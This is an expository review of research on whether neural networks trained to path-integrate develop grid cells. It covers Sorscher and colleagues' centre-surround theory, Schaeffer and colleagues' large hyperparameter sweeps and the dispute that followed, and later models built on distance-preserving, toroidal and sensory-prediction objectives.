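| Height of centre ÷ height of surround | Strongest frequency (radians per metre) | Expected hexagonal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No lattice |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0.82 m |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.91 m |
| 8 | 5.7 | 1.28 m |
| 16 | 0 | No lattice |

The strongest frequency is above zero only for height ratios between about 2.8 and 16. Below that range the surround dominates, and above it the surround is so weak that the target behaves like a plain Gaussian. For ratios close to 16, though, the strongest frequency has a wavelength longer than the arena. A DoS with these widths has a ratio close to 4, so it falls within the range even if the heights aren't tuned.

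By choosing the width of the place cells, researchers also set the spacing of the grid. Doubling the widths of both the centre and the surround doubles the spacing. For a surround twice as wide as the centre and a ratio of 4, the formula gives a spacing of 7.5 times the centre width. This agrees with the simulations of Dordek and colleagues, in which the spacing grew by about 7.5 units for each unit increase in place-cell width.

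### A spacing ratio that came from the box

To see whether modules would form, Dordek and colleagues also trained a network with 50 outputs, each learning from what the earlier ones had left unexplained. The most hexagonal outputs fell into two groups, with spacings in a ratio of about 1.4. The researchers noted that this was close to the 1.42 measured in rats, although their model never produced more than two groups.

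Sorscher and colleagues also found spacings separated by a factor of 1.4 when they simulated many units with a Gaussian target, but they traced the ratio to the simulated room. In a square box whose opposite edges join, the lowest available frequencies are in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8, and √2 is about 1.41. They had chosen this box for convenience, and they doubted that the effect could explain the modules in the brain. Dordek and colleagues' result probably has the same origin, because their box was also square with joined edges, and in their analysis the second group of waves has about √2 times the frequency of the first. The match with the rat data is therefore a good example of an artifact. It was close and appeared in two separate models, but it depended on the shape of the arena.

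The theory also predicts too many modules. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a network of 4,096 units trained on targets with a broad spectrum should develop hundreds of different spacings, whereas rodents have an estimated four to eight modules.

### What the theory assumes

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, identify two critical assumptions about the target. The first is that the place cell population has the same statistics everywhere, so the correlation between two locations depends only on their relative position. If place cells cluster near walls and rewards, or if their fields vary in width, the eigenvectors of C need not be plane waves and the maps need not repeat. The second is that each target has a centre and a surround in suitable proportions. Schaeffer and colleagues checked both against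 recordings of real place cells and concluded that neither is likely to hold.

Sorscher and colleagues' partial answer is that the target does not have to consist of place cells, because any set of stable spatial responses with the same correlations would produce the same grids. This holds mathematically and makes the theory more general, but it does not identify which cells in the brain, if any, have those correlations.

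Other assumptions concern the network. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the theory treats each hidden unit's activity as a function of position from the start, whereas a recurrent network that receives only velocities acquires such a map only as it learns to path-integrate. The theory also requires the hidden units' maps to be uncorrelated, although cells in a real module have heavily overlapping fields. Its predictions for recurrent networks are therefore extrapolations from a simpler problem, and only training many such networks can show how often they hold.

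### A theory of targets or of path integrators

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the theory describes "Fourier structure in supervised targets" and has little to do with path integration. Their best evidence is the single-layer network in Sorscher and colleagues' 2019 paper. It was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activity of a hidden layer, and it developed hexagonal grids without a velocity signal.

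The derivation supports the objection, because velocity does not appear in any of its equations. It also makes the agreement between the three architectures weaker evidence that the task demands hexagons, because the networks, though very different, shared a training target. The only other thing the autoencoder shared with the other networks that could explain the hexagons was the non-negativity constraint.

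Sorscher and colleagues agree that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration, and they cite Dordek and colleagues' model as a counterexample. But they claim that the theory explains when and why path integrators develop grids. A path integrator that has to report its position as place-cell activity must also solve the reconstruction problem, and the theory predicts which lattice it will use. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied to their critics in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, arguing that hexagonal grids emerge when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. In their 2019 paper, they acknowledged that they had not explained how recurrent networks learn to hold their patterns steady and move them as the animal moves.

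The two sides agree on most of the mathematics and disagree mainly about what explains the lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case, because the theory itself implies that changing the training target can remove the lattice from a network that still has to path-integrate, while removing path integration leaves the lattice in place.

Path integration seems to affect how the grid lattices align. Dorrell and Whittington report that models trained only to reconstruct DoG place cells produce two groups of grids, oriented 30° apart. Experimenters have not seen this in animals. Recurrent networks that must also path-integrate develop a single module with aligned axes.

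## Retraining experiments: how often grid-like units appear

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks for their 2022 paper, *No Free Lunch*, to estimate the probability that a network will develop grid cells when it learns to path-integrate. Sorscher and colleagues published a reply within months, a rejoinder followed in 2023, and researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how much the results matter.

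### The design of the sweep

In a hyperparameter sweep, researchers train networks with many combinations of settings and compare the results. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the usual task and the 2.2 m arena, and varied these settings:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Simple recurrent network, LSTM, and two other gated networks (GRU and UGRNN) |
| Nonlinearity | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or none |
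| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | SGD, Adam or RMSProp |
| Training target | Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, Gaussian, DoG or DoS |
| Loss | Squared error for Cartesian coordinates, geodesic distance for polar ones, cross-entropy for simulated place cells |
| Other | Dropout, method of choosing starting weights, weight penalty, seed |

For the place-cell targets, they also varied the width of the bumps, the relative width of the surround, the number of fields per cell, and whether the bumps had the same width in all cells. For DoG targets, they also varied the relative heights of the centre and surround. Training every combination would have taken too much computing, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers.

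A network counted as a path integrator if its average position error was below 10 cm, less than 5 per cent of the arena's width. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds because the network receives its starting position and, in the sweeps over coordinate and Gaussian targets, the training paths were only 20 to 40 steps long. A low error therefore shows that the network can track its position accurately over a short path, but not over a long one, where a grid code's error correction might matter more.

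The test for grid cells was deliberately lenient. A network counted as possibly having them if a single unit had a grid score above a threshold, 0.8 in the main comparison. If one irregular map in a thousand passed by accident, a network of 1,024 independent units would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. This rule therefore overcounts networks with grid cells, which makes a low count more convincing. But it also treats a network with one passing unit like a network with hundreds, so Schaeffer and colleagues also compared whole distributions of grid scores.

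### Which targets produced lattices

Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, whatever their target, but few developed even one possible grid-like unit. Lattices of any shape appeared almost exclusively with the DoS target. Schaeffer and colleagues report in their rejoinder that this target does not improve path integration, so a modeller who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose it.

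Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices in networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates. Cueva and Wei's networks developed rectangular grids with the same target, but only when training included noise in every unit and a penalty on activity. Schaeffer and colleagues don't list either among the settings they varied. Their result shows that a coordinate target is not enough by itself to produce grids, but it isn't a failed replication of Cueva and Wei's experiment.

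Schaeffer and colleagues also trained networks with DeepMind's Gaussian target and architecture, and found neither square nor hexagonal grids once they removed dropout. This agrees with what Banino and colleagues had reported about their own network.

Even the successful networks did not form multiple modules. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained DoS networks with a range of target widths, the spacings within almost every network clustered around a single value, which rose steadily with the target width. The spacing is therefore not a prediction about the brain, because the researcher sets it by choosing the width. When they pooled networks with gradually increasing widths to imitate an animal with several modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 typical of rodents. This is weaker evidence, because the ratios depend partly on the size of the steps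 between the chosen widths.

Real place cells vary much more than the simulated ones, with fields of different widths and often several fields per cell. To test the effect of this variety, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the DoS settings that had given the best grids: ReLU units, a centre 12 cm wide and a surround twice as wide. They then gave each simulated place cell its own number of fields, four on average, and drew centre widths uniformly from 6 cm to 1 m. The surrounds were 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide as the centres. The networks still tracked position accurately, but no grid-like units formed.

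This experiment changed the typical width as well as the variety of widths. The average centre was 53 cm wide, more than four times the 12 cm that had produced grids, and roughly a quarter of the surrounds were wider than the arena. The grids may therefore have disappeared because the fields were broad rather than because their widths varied. Varying the widths slightly around 12 cm would show how much variation is possible before the grids disappear.

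### The target in the papers and the target in the code

While reproducing the earlier results, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code for a series of papers, including Sorscher and colleagues' 2019 paper, didn't match the papers' description of the target. The papers described a difference of Gaussians (DoG) whose two bumps had equal heights, but the code computed a difference of softmaxes (DoS). With the usual widths, this DoS is close to a DoG whose centre is four times as high as its surround.

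This difference determines whether grids appear. Schaeffer and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the equal-height DoG, varying the overall width and the relative width of the surround. As the theory predicts, none of the networks developed grids.

Anyone who followed the papers without reading the code would therefore have failed to reproduce the grids and might have blamed the seed or the optimiser. The choice was visible in the public code, but the papers omitted it, and it influenced the result more than the path-integration task did.

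### Runs inside the predicted range

A DoG can also have unequal heights, and the theory predicts grids for a limited range of heights. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by varying the heights while keeping the widths at values that had worked for the DoS. No lattices formed outside the predicted range, and most networks within it had grid scores similar to or worse than those of filtered noise.

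A denser search of the range then used heights close to those of the DoS. Only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the DoS networks. In that run, the centre was 3.57 times as high as the surround, close to the ratio of 4 that imitates a DoS. Two networks with the same settings but different seeds had poor scores.

The figure of 1 in 1,086 is the proportion of runs that beat the best available networks, not the proportion with any grid-like units. The comparison with noise is better evidence that grids were rare, because it describes most of the runs. If the researchers had used only the successful seed, without the other two runs at the same setting, they might have concluded that 3.57 was ideal. Three seeds are still too few to tell whether this setting produces grids a third of the time or almost never.

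These results are a problem for the theory, which predicts nearly the same lattice for a DoS and for a DoG that imitates it. One remaining difference is that the DoS sums to zero at every location. A matched DoG sums only approximately to zero, with the largest errors near the walls and where the randomly scattered place cells are crowded or sparse. This might explain the different results, since a constant part of the signal can dominate learning, but the sweep did not isolate its effect.

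### The reply: grids where the theory predicts them

In November 2022, Sorscher and colleagues replied that the results were "entirely consistent" with their theory. According to the rejoinder by Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group also read the 2022 paper as suggesting that the earlier work involved "non-transparent fine-tuning".

The table compares the theory's predictions for ReLU networks with the results of the retraining experiments, including those in the rejoinder.

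| Target | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoG with equal heights | No lattice | No lattice |
| DoG with other heights outside the predicted range | No lattice | No lattice |
| DoG with heights inside the range | Hexagonal lattice | Usually no better than noise |
| DoS about 12 cm wide | Hexagonal lattice | Hexagonal and square lattices |
| DoS with varied widths and several fields per cell | No reason to expect a lattice | No lattice |
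| Gaussian, in a simple recurrent network | Lattice that depends on the arena | No lattice |

The reply is right about the failures that the theory predicts, which include several of the most striking negative results. For example, the theory rules out grids for the equal-height DoG target, so their absence there does not refute it. The theory is less successful at predicting where grids will appear. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that having the right frequencies in the target is necessary but not sufficient for grids.

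How much scattered failures damage the theory depends on how strongly one states it. In the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues claim only that suitable networks "will have a tendency to develop hexagonal grid maps", which allows for such failures. But the failures contradict the stronger claim in the reply that grids emerge "precisely when" the theory predicts them.

The two groups also disagree about how openly the earlier papers presented the target's role. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the 2023 paper's highlights, summary and introduction left out the importance of the DoG or DoS target. This is a fair criticism of emphasis, but Sorscher and colleagues do call centre-surround outputs "essential" in a short description on the paper's first page, and their results section explains what happens without them.

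### The rejoinder: width, dropout and square lattices

The most direct conflict over data concerned the width of the DoS target. In the original sweep of widths from 8 to 20 cm, modest changes could make the grids disappear. The reply described the grids as robust to width but, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, tested only 11 to 13 cm. The only other difference they could find in the published settings was that their networks had 1,024 recurrent units and the reply's had 4,096.

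In a 2022 conference poster, Schaeffer and colleagues reported repeating their sweep with 4,096 units. The grids were just as sensitive to width as before, and all the networks still tracked position well. Network size therefore does not explain the disagreement. Both groups' observations can be correct, because a result can be stable within about 8 per cent of the best width and still fail across a wider range.

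Some failures with the widest targets would not count against the theory. It predicts a spacing of 7.5 times the centre width, which is 1.5 m for a 20 cm target, and an arena 2.2 m wide is too small to show such a lattice clearly. Failures near 8 cm would count against it more, because the predicted spacing is only 60 cm.

The groups also disagreed about Gaussian targets. Sorscher and colleagues released new code that produced square lattices from them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network than those in the Sorscher group's earlier work. It consisted of an LSTM followed by a layer with 50 per cent dropout, similar to DeepMind's network. The lattices appeared in that layer but not in the recurrent units. They disappeared when the researchers reduced dropout to 30 per cent, lowered the learning rate or switched to the SGD optimiser.

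None of the features that produced the lattices was necessary for good path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues report on the poster that the lattices disappeared and the loss fell when they removed dropout or changed the number of paths in each training batch. The evidence on the learning rate is less clear, because the text of the rejoinder says that a high rate does not improve accuracy, while a figure caption in its appendix says that it does.

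With the new code, Gaussian targets can produce square lattices, which the theory allows. But the theory's equations don't include dropout, learning rate or optimiser, so they can't explain why the lattices depend on these settings. Here the training procedure influences the result at least as much as the target does.

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained the simpler recurrent networks on Gaussian targets from 5 to 50 cm wide, in steps of 2.5 cm. By their reading of the theory, ReLU networks should have developed hexagonal lattices and tanh networks square ones. Neither kind of network scored higher than filtered noise. This sweep covered more than 177,000 units, according to the poster, but units in the same network share a seed and a target, so the number of networks is a better measure of the evidence. Another sweep on the poster had over 12,000 units, which is only about a dozen networks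 if each had 1,024 units.

In the rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim that non-negative activity favours hexagons. They trained DoS networks with the recommended settings and three seeds for each nonlinearity. Replacing tanh with ReLU raised the hexagonal scores, as the theory predicts, but it raised the scores for square symmetry even more. The activity maps confirmed that the same networks contained both kinds of lattice. Training lasted 20 times longer than in Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper, so the square lattices are unlikely to have been a temporary stage on the way to hexagons.

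The square maps are less surprising than the rejoinder suggests. In Dordek and colleagues' calculation, hexagonal maps had only a slight advantage over square ones, and that need not eliminate every alternative in a network with thousands of units. Sorscher and colleagues had also written that non-hexagonal maps were possible, though not optimal. Still, the square maps show that non-negative activity does not make every lattice hexagonal.

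### What a sweep's success rate means

The argument over widths shows that the success rate of a sweep is hard to interpret, because it depends on the range of widths sampled. Suppose that grids appeared at every width from 11 to 13 cm and at no other. Researchers who sampled evenly within that range would find grids in all their networks. Those who sampled evenly from 8 to 20 cm would find them in 17 per cent, and those who sampled from 5 to 50 cm in 4 per cent.

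The success rate among the 11,000 networks would likewise have been lower with more coordinate targets and higher with more DoS targets. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they favoured settings known to produce grids, so their search was, if anything, biased against their own conclusion. This answers the charge that they filled the sweep with hopeless settings, but the rate is still not the probability of grids emerging in nature, because the brain's properties were not drawn at random from a list of optimisers and target widths. If the brain has the properties that produce grids, their rarity in the sweep is irrelevant to whether path integration explains grid cells.

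The success rate is more informative about modellers. Most settings in the sweep produced accurate path integrators without grids. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that such models would probably not have predicted grid cells if experimenters had not already discovered them. The sweep supports this inference well because it covered settings that a modeller might reasonably have tried.

Other conclusions do not depend on how often each setting appears. The sweep produced thousands of accurate networks without grid-like units, so the task, as trained here, does not require them. Comparisons that change one setting at a time are also informative. For example, dropout affected the lattices in the Gaussian networks, and that effect does not depend on how many of those networks the researchers trained. Such a comparison is valid only for the settings that stayed fixed, so an effect found in an LSTM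 may not carry over to a simple recurrent network.

Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a general reason to expect these results. A task may force every successful network to represent the same quantity, such as position, but a large network can spread that quantity over its units in many ways. They therefore expect networks and brains to agree more often on the overall representation than on the tuning of single neurons. On this view, the networks in the sweep all encode position but differ in the units that encode it, which favours weak universality over strong.

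Newer studies also use sweeps to test how robust their models are. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports a sweep over ten values each of a leak rate, a noise level and the fraction of sensory input that the model masks. Each of the 1,000 combinations was trained once, with a different seed and 200,000 weight updates. Averaging over the 100 networks that share one value, such as a noise level, shows the overall effect of that value while smoothing out differences between seeds. But with one seed per combination, the sweep can't show whether an isolated failure comes from the settings or the seed. That distinction can matter, since only one of the three DoG siblings succeeded.

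### Whether tuning undermines the explanation

In a review published by *eLife* in 2026, one reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article argued that modellers can learn two things from a network with grid-like units. If they already know the brain's constraints, and a network with those constraints develops grid cells when it learns a task, that supports the idea that grid cells serve that task. If they already know what grid cells are for, the network can help identify the constraints. But a modeller who tries to learn both at once can adjust the settings until grid cells appear, which the reviewer said prevents strong conclusions about either the function or the settings. Critics have made this complaint about Sorscher and colleagues' work.

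Dorrell and Whittington rejected the distinction. They regard a theory as the complete procedure that produces its predictions, including the settings. On this view, sensitivity to those settings means that the theory is "only correct within the given parameter range". They had never found this as damning as Schaeffer and colleagues did. They added that theories without adjustable numbers instead make strong assumptions, which play the same role. They recommend that modellers run parameter sweeps and say how the results limit their claims.

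Finding grids in only a narrow range of settings does not refute the theory that path integration is the function of grid cells. But if researchers chose those settings because grids appeared, they can't use the same grids as evidence for the theory.

Experimenters can check some settings against recordings from animals. They can measure the width of place fields, for example, so a theory that depends on that width can be tested in animals. The choice between Adam and SGD and the number of paths in a training batch have no obvious counterparts in the brain. A lattice that depends on choices like these, as the square lattices from Gaussian targets did, is more likely to be an artifact.

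A tuned model can also gain support by reproducing a finding it wasn't tuned to reproduce. Another reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington cites a 2025 study by Redman and colleagues, who found small differences in orientation and spacing among grid cells in the same module. Sorscher and colleagues' model loosely reproduced this variation, although its designers were aiming for regular hexagons.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that deep learning needs tuning, and say their criticism is of implausible targets and of the claim that grid cells follow naturally from path integration. Dorrell and Whittington largely agree about the target, and consider the DoG a more serious problem for the model than its sensitivity to settings. They still call it well established that recurrent networks "robustly learn grid cells" when the task combines path integration, an encoding of position and biological constraints,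 though they admit it is unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. In the 2022 sweep, networks with non-negative units and accurate position estimates usually failed to develop grids, so "robustly" can apply only after a modeller has chosen a suitable encoding and the right constraints.

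## Other training objectives, with and without grid cells

Several groups have tried to obtain grid cells without a centre-surround target. Most of them constrain the activity of the hidden units, for example by requiring equal steps to change it by equal amounts. These constraints affect the units more directly than a loss on the output does, so the modeller has to justify each one.

### Codes that preserve distance

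Let g(x) be the list of unit activities when the animal is at position x. The code is a conformal isometry if a short step Δx always moves the activity by a proportional distance:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

The scale s is the same for every starting point and direction. A code made only of parallel stripes does not meet this condition, because a step along the stripes does not change the code. A code that meets it gives the animal an undistorted internal map of its surroundings, at least over short distances.

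The condition alone does not select hexagons. In a code made of waves of equal strength and wavelength, two waves at right angles (a square code) satisfy it as well as three waves 60° apart (a hexagonal code) when steps are very short. The hexagonal code does better for longer steps. When a step covers about a third of a wavelength, the square code changes 9 per cent more along the diagonal than along an axis, while the largest difference between directions in the hexagonal code is about 0.3 per cent.

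Dorrell and Whittington describe a 2024 model by Pettersen and colleagues, *Self-supervised grid cells without path integration*, whose loss applies the condition to pairs of positions x and x′:

E[exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²]

The squared bracket is the mismatch between distance on the floor and distance in activity. The exponential gives weight only to pairs closer than about σ. Activity can't be negative, ‖g(x)‖ is fixed at 1, and a further term depends on the sum of all the activities. The review's text calls this term a penalty, but the review's formula gives it the opposite sign. The model produces hexagonal grids with a single spacing, which σ controls, without doing path integration. If σ is much larger than the room, the best code consists of place cells instead.

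Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, built the condition into a recurrent network instead of adding it to the loss. Before each update, the network rescales the length Δr of the animal's step:

Δr̄ = sΔr / ‖f(g, θ)‖

Here f(g, θ) is the rate at which the activity would change for a step in direction θ. The division shortens steps that would move the activity too far and lengthens those that would move it too little. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

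L₀ = E[(A(x, x′) − g(x)·u(x′))²]

L₁ = E[‖g(x + Δx) − F(g(x), Δx)‖²]

L₀ is the error in reproducing simulated place cells. A(x, x′) is the activity at x of the place cell centred on x′, and u(x′) lists that cell's read-out weights, which can't be negative. L₁ is the path-integration error, the gap between the network's update F and the correct code for the new position. The place cells in this version were plain Gaussians 7 cm wide in a 1 m arena, although Dorrell and Whittington associate this line of work with difference-of-Gaussians read-outs.

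The average grid score was 0.86 in a linear network and 0.87 in nonlinear ones, and more than 80 per cent of units passed DeepMind's threshold of 0.37. Without the rescaling, the maps turned into stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns, which is good evidence that preserving distance matters in this network. The model does not explain why modules exist, because Xu and colleagues divided the units into modules in advance and gave each its own scale. They report that the spacings clustered around 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01, with ratios of 1.37 and 1.31 that resemble those in rodents, but the ratio between the first two clusters is 1.64, not 1.37.

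Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for hexagons, but it is less convincing than the experiments. Its last step is that a hexagonal lattice fits more waves than a square one into the range of frequencies needed to build a Gaussian place cell. This is true if the two lattices have equal spacing in frequency. But an earlier step requires equal spacing on the floor, and in that case the square lattice fits about 15 per cent more waves.

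### One matrix for each movement

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, started from path integration and dropped place cells altogether. They required that each movement Δx have a single matrix T(Δx) that updates the code correctly from every position:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

Suppose the activities of two units follow a cosine and a sine of an animal's position on a straight track, both with a wavelength of 50 cm. A step of 12.5 cm rotates this pair of activities by 90° wherever the animal starts, so one rotation matrix is enough for that step. In general, the requirement means that every unit's map is a constant plus a sum of waves. N units must also have fewer than N/2 frequencies in total, because each frequency needs both a sine and a cosine. Here the waves follow from path integration, whereas in Sorscher and colleagues' theory they came from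 the statistics of the target.

A code that is the same everywhere would meet this requirement and be useless. Dorrell and colleagues therefore minimise a loss that separates positions:

L = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

The exponential is large when two positions have similar codes, and σ is measured in units of neural activity rather than physical distance. The function p(x) describes how often the animal visits x, and χ(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²) removes most of the pressure to separate the codes for positions closer than about l. Activity can't be negative, and each unit's average squared activity is fixed.

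Instead of training a network on paths, Dorrell and colleagues adjusted the frequencies and strengths of the waves directly. The result was three modules of roughly hexagonal grid cells. They explain the shape in steps, which they support with simulations but do not prove:

1. As in Dordek and colleagues' calculation, the best maps stay above zero with the smallest possible added constant. Adding waves at multiples of the same frequency reduces the constant, which makes the map a lattice.
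2. The units have few frequencies to share. They can all stay above zero only by using the same waves with different shifts, which makes them shifted copies of one another.
3. Waves much longer than the visited area hardly vary within it, and waves shorter than l distinguish only positions that are already close enough to ignore. The useful frequencies lie between these limits, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into that band.

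Removing any of the three main components eliminated the grids. Without non-negativity, the maps were wavy and irregular. Without the separation loss, they were random mixtures of waves, and without the matrix requirement, they had bumps at scattered positions.

### How several modules arise

The exponential in this loss also produces several modules. Under a simpler loss that rewards the squared distance between codes, moving two codes from 3 to 4 units apart gains 7, while moving two identical codes 1 unit apart gains only 1. With the exponential and σ = 1, the first change gains about 0.01 and the second about 0.39, so optimisation concentrates on positions whose codes are still close together.

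When the spacings of two modules form a simple ratio, their combined pattern repeats sooner, which makes many positions hard to tell apart. Spacings of 50 and 75 cm repeat together every 150 cm, for example, while 50 and 70 cm repeat together only every 350 cm. Within a module, though, the frequencies must be multiples of one another to keep activity above zero. Separate modules with unrelated spacings can keep activity above zero and still distinguish positions. In the simulations, a small population formed one module, and more modules appeared as the number of units grew or σ shrank.

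Schaeffer and colleagues, who had run the large retraining sweep, obtained several modules in a trained network in *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023). The network has no position target. In its update rule, the movement a(t) determines the recurrent weights:

g(t+1) = σ(W(a(t)) g(t) + b)

Activity is non-negative and has a fixed length. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

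L = λ₁L_separation + λ₂L_invariance + λ₃L_isometry + λ₄L_capacity

The separation term uses the same exponential as Dorrell and colleagues' loss. The invariance term requires different paths to the same place to produce the same code, the isometry term preserves distance, and the capacity term limits how much of the activity space the code occupies.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only these two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. Both models use the same separation term, so their agreement is closer to one result than to two independent ones. Neither model can explain conjunctive cells, because movement acts by changing the weights, so no unit needs to be tuned to it.

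| Model | Hexagonal maps | Aligned, shifted copies | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Built in | No |
| Dorrell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The best code when neurons are scarce

Dorrell and Whittington place these results in a scheme with two choices: whether the code must support path integration, and whether the loss is linear or nonlinear. A linear loss corresponds to reading out position as a weighted sum of activities. It makes little use of combinations of cells. Ten on-off neurons can mark ten positions if each position has its own neuron, and 1,024 if each has its own combination, but recognising a combination takes a nonlinear decoder. When there are fewer neurons than positions to distinguish,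 the best codes are:

| | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear loss | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Grid cells are therefore never the most efficient code for position alone. The scheme also explains why most earlier models, whose losses were linear in this sense, produced only one module. The evidence for it comes from optimising codes directly, with non-negative activity of fixed length, so it doesn't show that a network trained on paths would find the same solutions.

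Whether a rat's neurons are scarce depends on the size of the space they have to cover. A rat has tens of thousands of grid cells. At a resolution of 5 cm, a 2.2 m square laboratory box contains about 1,900 positions, so place cells would be enough, but a 100 m square contains 4 million. The scheme therefore favours grid cells only if the code evolved for ranges much larger than the box.

### Why aligned lattices point to path integration

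Path integration aligns the lattices because it limits the number of frequencies, each of which needs its own place in the update matrix. A simple hexagonal lattice needs three waves, and every shifted copy uses the same three, but a lattice rotated by 30° needs three new ones. Without path integration this limit disappears, and rotated lattices help distinguish positions that would be confused if the lattices were aligned.

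Results from trained models are consistent with this reasoning. Pettersen and colleagues' distance-preserving loss produced grids in two loose groups oriented 30° apart, as difference-of-Gaussians targets do, and adding path integration again aligned the axes. This alignment is stronger evidence for the role of path integration than the hexagonal patterns are, because the hexagons formed without path integration in both cases.

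### Path integration without grid cells

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a network that path-integrates and has no grid-like units. Its 500 recurrent ReLU units receive velocity and a signal identifying which of six simulated rooms the animal is in. They feed 100 output units with activities pᵢ, from which a fixed formula computes the position:

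x̂ = Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

The centre μᵢ is the average position at which unit i is active, weighted by its activity. The estimate x̂ is therefore an average of the centres of the currently active units. The loss is the squared position error plus a penalty on recurrent activity:

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖g‖₁]

Most of the active recurrent units came to resemble border cells, which fire along the edges of an enclosure, and many of the output units resembled place cells. The average position error settled at about 0.15, roughly 2.5 times the length of the simulated animal's average step.

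The network trained on paths of 500 steps and was not given its starting position, so the result avoids the weakness of the short paths in Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep. But the simulated animal always turned before leaving the room, which gave the network a weak boundary signal, and the network relied on these encounters with the walls to work out its position. The fixed formula also gives each output unit a single centre, which favours place-like outputs. Pettersen and colleagues conclude that path integration does not require grid cells, but allow that the brain may still use them for it.

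This is consistent with the scheme of optimal codes, which requires one update that works at every position. A network that represents distance from the walls of six familiar rooms can use updates that depend on the room. Grid cells may therefore be a solution to the stricter task of tracking movement the same way everywhere, including in places the animal has never visited.

When Pettersen and colleagues pooled the output units' centres over 100 long paths, the centres formed a roughly hexagonal arrangement, especially in the open square rooms. A hexagonal arrangement is the most efficient way to spread points over a floor, so it can arise even when no unit has a repeating map.

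### Toroidal codes

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, ask which features of the grid code follow from the task and which need further assumptions. They give two arguments that the joint activity must lie on a torus. In the first, the code has to support movements that add up in any order. If activity is also bounded and varies continuously, the only two-dimensional shape that allows this is a torus. The second argument starts from a surface of activity that is flat, finite and without edges. For such a surface, the Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates the curvature K to a whole number χ that describes its overall shape:

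∫ K dA = 2πχ

A flat surface has K = 0 everywhere, so χ must be 0. Only the torus and the Klein bottle have χ = 0, and the Klein bottle does not keep left and right distinct.

To test whether a torus leads to hexagonal maps, the researchers built one into a small feedforward network with 32 output units and trained the network to preserve local distances. Hexagonal maps appeared only when the torus had an intermediate size in activity space. Smaller tori gave diffuse maps, and larger ones gave square maps. A torus and a distance-preserving loss therefore don't guarantee hexagonal maps, and the paper does not establish what selects them.

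In the first argument, the torus follows from the assumption that the network tracks movement as if space had no boundary, but a code for a room with walls can have edges. When Pettersen and colleagues projected the border-cell network's recurrent activity into three dimensions, the result resembled the shape of each room, though they did not test for a torus and such projections can distort shapes.

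### Leaky units and sensory prediction

Another recent change concerns the units themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, let each unit keep a fraction 1 − α of its previous activity:

g(t+1) = (1 − α) g(t) + α σ(W g(t) + I a(t))

The average grid score was 0.334 without this leak and higher for values of α between 0.6 and 1. In tests with noisy velocity signals, the best values were 0.90 to 0.95, at which a unit keeps 5 to 10 per cent of its activity. On paths of 20 steps, the position error fell from 5.50 to 5.05 cm. However, the training target was the same difference of softmaxes that Sorscher and colleagues had used. Leak can therefore sharpen a lattice that the target already favours, but it is not an independent way to produce grid cells.

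*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* is a better candidate. Its network of 2,048 units predicts the next sensory observation from the animal's turning and speed and a noisy, partly masked version of the current observation. The loss contains no place cells, coordinates or distance condition, but the network follows Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them.

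In the main run, 307 units were place-like and 58 had grid scores above 0.3. Across ten seeds, the number of place-like units hardly varied (299 ± 5), but the number of grid-like units varied much more (30 ± 19). Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the main run's count from 58 to 542, and the researchers used this lower threshold for their sweep of 1,000 settings. Irregular maps can easily pass a lenient test, as happened with DeepMind's network. When the researchers removed Dale's law, the count above 0.3 fell from 58 to 3. But 3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below the average of the ten seeds that kept the law, so establishing the effect would require several seeds without it.

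### How independent the objectives are

Dorrell and Whittington take the variety of successful models as a sign that the explanation is robust to modelling choices. Pettersen and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that if many different constraints can produce grid-like units, and networks can path-integrate without such units, then path integration alone does not define grid cells. Both groups treat the objectives as more different than they are.

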